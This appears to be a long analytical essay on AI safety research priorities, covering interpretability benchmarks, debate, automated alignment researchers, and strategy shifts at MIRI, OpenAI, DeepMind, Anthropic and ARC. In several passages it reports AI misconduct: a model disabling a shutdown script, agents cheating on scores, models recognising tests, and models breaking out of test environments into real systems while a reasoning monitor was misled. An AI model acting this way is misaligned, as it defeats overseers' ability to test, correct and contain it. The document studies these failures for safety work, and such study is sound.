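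Jørgensen and Hansen add that comparing other methods with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This won't matter to someone who just wants a poem about baseball, but it matters more for safety, where people worry about a model that disregards its instructions or a user who overrides them. AxBench doesn't test either case.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a task closer to safety. They tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also made dangerous-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test set used jailbreaks absent from the training data. The team expected the autoencoders to do well on these, because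 accidental patterns should be less likely to mislead a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features.

A linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, measured on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could fit it, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

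The autoencoders did help clean the data. One feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this probably helped the linear probe, so the final scores slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in the method, and they turned to other work. But they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should do best at this task, and they warned against reading too much into any one negative result.

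A method that does worse than others on average might still improve results when combined with them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this by adding sparse autoencoders to combinations of ordinary classifiers. The autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement. This is stronger evidence against using them this way than a low ranking would be.

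### Debate against simpler oversight

The best-known comparisons of debate date from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that the debating models could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. However, the lower figures are easy to beat because they come from judges who had no help and hadn't read the story.

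Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong, is a stronger baseline for debate to beat. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where everyone had the same information. Those tasks are more important because people hope to use debate on reasoning that is too hard for them, not just on documents they haven't read.

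*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) later examined what happens as the debaters become much more capable than the judge, measuring the gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%, the paper estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. Its estimates for three other oversight games were between 9% and 14%. The games set different tasks, so these figures don't rank the methods.

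### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have begun to run such experiments. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

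In the largest study so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

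Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across all benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, and a monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger AI.

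The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, within a range from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved results on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to unseen ones, so the variety of tests mattered.

#### The comparison with human researchers

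Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Someone who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method works.

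The most striking published figures concern deception, where the best method from each of the agents' several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while all six human proposals averaged 20%. Anthropic also says in its summary that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of attempts and let people use the same equipment and see their scores.

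### What cheap research would do to the number of approaches

The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Chen and colleagues put an agent's computing fees at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's pay for eight hours, and would produce about 150 methods. The agents' fees don't include the cost of the processors used for training.

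Lower costs can widen the range of research, just as higher stakes can. If each group of researchers in the earlier illustration cost a tenth as much, the funder would start to support the long shot when success was worth 4 rather than 40. Researchers could therefore test more approaches even if nobody became more worried about extinction.

So far, though, automated attempts have mostly produced variations on familiar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Chen and colleagues call the result a "method monoculture". For two of the failures studied, however, the agents switched to a different training method when it began to score better.

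Giving each agent a human idea to start from did not improve the results. Requiring novelty had more effect. In two extra experiments, a language model rejected any proposal it did not find original enough, and the winning methods then scored higher than the human ideas on the same kind of novelty rating. On a separate behavioural test, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

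Zollman's model suggests that sharing results could make a monoculture worse. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' forum, however, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23.3%. They tried this only once, and the search lasted at most two days, so the result is weak evidence about a field that might spend ten years on the wrong idea. Across the ten failures, the agents made about four-fifths of their progress in the first quarter of the search, and how widely they explored had no clear connection with how well they did.

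These agents can quickly test more training methods. But the rules require every method to retrain an existing model in half an hour, which makes it harder to start a new approach based on a different idea for making AI safe.

### The limits of benchmarks as a common measure

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues studied dozens of models. They combined each model's results on ability tests into a capability score, then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Results on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with the capability score. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

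Researchers have since designed some tests to separate honesty from ability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and others, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie, so a model that is wrong out of ignorance can still count as honest. Chen and colleagues used MASK to measure deception. They also compared each model with itself before and after training, which removes differences in ability between models.

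A model can still score higher on safety by becoming less useful. In a longer experiment, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best method that Chen and colleagues accepted scored about 22 out of 100. Another scored 48, but they rejected it because the model also refused more harmless requests.

The checks on ability were fairly loose as well. In the main experiment, the ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The samples were too small for the check to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. It could rule out a collapse, but it could miss a loss that a customer might well notice.

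Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The monitor might miss an agent that hid its cheating more carefully.

Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. In the experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested, but they compared the trained model with the same model before training. A model that could already tell a test from real use would pass as long as training didn't make it better at doing so.

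Success on today's models also does not guarantee success on more capable ones. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but none of the models tested had more than 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. That is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 spent those hours improving the model's results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody checked whether the gains would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning.

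AuditBench suggests that auditing results from one model may not carry over to another. Its tools worked on models that were easy to audit but often failed on models better trained in concealment, even though all the models started from the same base model. A future system that hides its aims without having been trained to might be even harder to audit.

### Approaches that rarely enter the contest

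Agent foundations has produced definitions and proofs, and an experiment that scores trained models can't sensibly score a definition of corrigibility. Systems that are safe by design would have to be built before they could be tested. Supporters of Scientist AI, for example, would need to train one from scratch to compare it with a chatbot. Even then, a small prototype would probably be less useful than a product that has had years of commercial investment.

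These approaches are therefore untested, which is easy to confuse with having failed. A funder comparing applications will see experimental results from one group and an argument from another, and the results will look like the safer choice. Automated research could widen this gap, since it makes such results easier to produce but does little for work that no benchmark can score. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests for them already existed. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice their mistakes.

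Critics can fairly reply that proponents of an approach shouldn't avoid testing it forever by pointing to systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can test some theoretical work without a trained model. For example, they could reject a proposed answer to MIRI's shutdown problem by showing which requirement it broke. Such checks can eliminate bad ideas with little effort, but they don't let a funder compare the remaining ideas with a better training method.

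## How urgency changed what particular groups work on

The best evidence for why a research group dropped one method for another is what it wrote at the time. These stated reasons need some caution, because a group announcing a new plan is usually also trying to persuade donors, recruits or politicians. Dates are more reliable. If a group changed course before the event that supposedly caused the change, that explanation is wrong.

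### MIRI's turn to policy and public argument

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes several changes in the organization's strategy. MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk, and began concentrating on agent foundations in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into new alignment projects that involved much more engineering. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities.

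MIRI's new plan was to persuade the major governments to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until humanity understood such systems far better and could secure them. If governments wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. In May 2024, MIRI said more bluntly that its communications work aimed to get frontier AI development shut down worldwide.

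MIRI gave two main reasons for its policy work. First, it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. Second, the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was TIME magazine's most visited page for a week, and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of had an even smaller chance.

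Poor results are an obvious rival explanation. Soares wrote in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", so MIRI was already looking for another plan. Shorter deadlines and a more receptive public help explain why it chose policy, but not why it gave up its previous priority. A change of leadership may also have mattered, since Malo Bourgon took over as head when the strategy changed, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Lack of money looks like a less likely cause, because MIRI (2024) had enough in reserve at the end of the year for about two more years.

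Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the decision in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research was its greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

One reader objected that MIRI had given up on the research too soon. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. If alignment researchers were making a similar mistake, their lack of progress would be weak evidence of how hard the problem is, and the remedy would be to support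 people who think differently.

MIRI set up new teams for its new strategy and continued some alignment research. Agent foundations was already a tiny part of the field's published work, so it probably suffered when MIRI, one of its few dedicated employers, turned its main attention elsewhere. Deep pessimism also led Yudkowsky and Soares to an unusual proposal, that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the more intelligent humans who result. Whether MIRI's change of course added or removed an approach depends on whether an international agreement to stop building advanced AI counts as an approach.

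### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The company thought superintelligence could arrive that decade and might lead to human extinction, and it expected techniques such as RLHF to fail on such systems.

The plan centred on one idea, the automated alignment researcher, but drew on several approaches. The team would use AI to help people supervise other AI, and study how a model applies what it has learned to tasks nobody can check. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods detected them. OpenAI expected to add new areas of research as it learned more. It promised the work 20% of the computing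 power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power.

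The promise was vague, which makes this hard to judge. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI could have provided almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. But managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, which suggests that other work came first. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that total doubled, the promised 20% would be 10% of the new total.

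Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of the models OpenAI was building and less theoretical work on distant ones. OpenAI's leaders cited high stakes both when they launched the team and when they defended what replaced it.

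Company politics may explain the closure at least as well as any view about research. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023. When Altman returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company, although he didn't formally leave until the following May. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the dispute, but another said it had existed from the beginning. If so, the dispute can't have caused the shortage, though it may have ended any hope of fixing it. All the sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, so the details come mostly from one side.

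Work on the team's ideas continued after it disbanded in May 2024, so the field may not have lost any approaches. In December 2023 the team had published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic later gave the same problem to its automated researchers. Leike also co-authored the 2025 study in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective.

### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

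Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. Around the start of December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent the past year shifting to work with more immediate uses in safety. Under the new plan, researchers choose an intermediate goal that would help make future AI safe. They then find a task on today's models that measures their progress toward it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers following their curiosity should stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that shows whether their findings are useful.

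The team's main example came from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. This made the test more informative, even though their understanding of the model's internals was still very incomplete.

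In another example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and told it clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority. After that it always complied, so the team didn't need to examine the network's internals. The team chose both examples to support its case, so they show that simple methods can work well, but not how often they do.

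The team was disappointed by how little progress full reverse-engineering had made, and said that newer models behave in ways worth studying directly. It also said it particularly valued work that would be useful within two to five years, in case human-level AI arrives that soon. But it would still want quick feedback if such AI were 20 years away, it said, because research goes faster when people can tell whether they are making progress. By the team's account, then, a short deadline strengthened the argument for changing its research but wasn't essential to it.

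The history also suggests that poor results mattered a lot. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview recorded in July 2025, reported that Neel Nanda, who leads the team, already considered the most ambitious version of the research "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled learning little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. He found it more productive to ask what people could do with the autoencoders, and simpler methods did better on some tasks. The employer may also have had some influence. One reader remarked that the new approach suits a large company because the goals are fairly easy to explain and the work requires the resources to tackle a series of tasks.

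Other replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* were more critical. One commenter argued that asking for results within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton could hardly have predicted what his mechanics would be good for. The commenter also complained that much of the field no longer aimed at the kind of understanding that could solve alignment. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk from AI considerably.

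The team said that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, though it admitted that its members disagreed about how much to do, and it didn't call for an end to full reverse-engineering. It argued that the next researcher to join would usually do more good on practical problems. The funder in the earlier illustration makes the same kind of judgement.

The change added pragmatic interpretability to the list of approaches. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treats it as a separate agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. But the agenda is at least partly a new name for research that was already under way, since the entry includes the hidden-objective study, which the DeepMind team had cited as an existing example of useful work.

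### Anthropic and OpenAI after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes the company's response. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built software that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. Most of the paused training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

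A much larger shift of staff had started in April, before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. Anthropic reasoned that its models had become worth stealing and that it was using far more autonomous agents, so its exposure was growing faster than its defences. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

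Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because faulty tasks were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Some could be solved only by cheating, which can teach a model to cheat elsewhere. During the freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

The July disclosures can't have caused either of the April changes. Both changes suggest that Anthropic was responding to more capable models and more hurried development well before it faced public criticism. But urgency had moved people towards the dangers the company already had in mind, and the security effort largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

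After the incidents, Anthropic's alignment researchers studied more closely how training leads to this behaviour. They trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew encouraged cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. The company suspects that its work in the spring prevented worse incidents. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the model was an extreme comparison, trained on tasks chosen for their faults.

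In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added new tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also found a weakness in layered protections. A monitor reading the model's reasoning in the worst incident would have missed the attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The new work strengthens Anthropic's existing evaluation, monitoring and training but doesn't introduce a different basic approach to making AI safe.

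Outside pressure is a plausible alternative explanation for the changes after July. Anthropic started searching its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had given no indication in its account that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic was also only months from going public, which gave it a commercial reason to look careful.

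OpenAI's failure was the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In its September 2026 account, *Path to Astra*, the company said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. That month it also proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. Requiring one during training would be harder, because the system isn't finished and developers have less behaviour to test. Such a rule would probably increase demand for evaluation, monitoring and interpretability, since these provide evidence about a particular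 model. Theoretical work would benefit mainly if regulators required an explanation of why test results should hold in new conditions.

### Why a few cases can't establish a trend

At least one prominent researcher moved the other way, returning to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director. ARC is a nonprofit that tries to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. In *Returning to ARC*, written after the Hugging Face attack, the director explains why an ambitious theoretical project is worth pursuing despite so much urgent work elsewhere.

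Most current alignment research tries to shape how models generalise, prevent them from doing harm, or detect misalignment, and a very capable model could defeat all of it at about the same time. ARC's director puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%. ARC offers a backup that might still work if they do. The director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%.

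That is a relative reduction of 2%. If success would halve the risk and ARC's work had no other benefits, the work would have to raise the chance of success by four percentage points, because 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. Nobody can measure these figures, and the person estimating them was also hiring for the project. In a reply to a reader, the director conceded that existing methods may well be good enough in principle and still fail because companies apply them badly. Improving how companies use them might then do more good than a backup.

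ARC's director and the DeepMind team both take short timelines seriously, but the director chose more theory while the team chose more practical work. Their beliefs about the stakes and the deadline can't by themselves explain the difference. They also disagree about how likely ambitious research is to succeed.

The other difficulty is that such cases tend to become known only when someone writes about them. A commenter thanked Nanda for explaining his team's change, adding that "Most people pivot quietly." Groups that don't change course rarely publish an essay saying so. The people with the shortest timelines may write the least. Jacob Hilton, then head of ARC, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing.

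These histories cover five of the roughly 70 organisations in the 2025 count of technical safety groups, and all five are unusually well known. A better study would choose its organisations before looking at what they did, perhaps by including every group in that count. It would record what their staff worked on each year and how soon they expected dangerous AI, then check whether groups that came to expect it sooner changed their work more than the others. It would also need to follow people who left, since some of Superalignment's work continued at other companies.

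### Slowing development as a response in its own right

Several of these groups now want AI development to slow down, but they mean quite different things by that. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which treats slower development as itself a response to the danger. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed such a letter. The company distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the industry, which needs governments and competitors to cooperate. Anthropic's own pauses were of the first kind and lasted weeks, while MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

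Efforts to slow AI development can compete with alignment research for money and people, as when MIRI prioritized policy over its own research. They can also support alignment research by giving it more time, which MIRI and Anthropic both argue it needs, though they disagree about most of the details. A long enough delay would make slow approaches worth funding again, like the two that the funder dropped in the earlier illustration.

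Industry-wide pacing also has to be enforceable. Anthropic wants a lawful mechanism that others can verify, since a company that slowed down alone might fall behind. MIRI acknowledges that an international halt would be very difficult to agree on and enforce, and for years it placed more hope in a technical solution for that reason.

ARC's director also questions how researchers would use the extra time. The director expects a successful effort to gain months or years, and thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Researchers could spend much of that time on immediate emergencies, leaving few people free to start an unfamiliar line of research. On this view, work on an approach that needs ten years of groundwork has to start before the delay.
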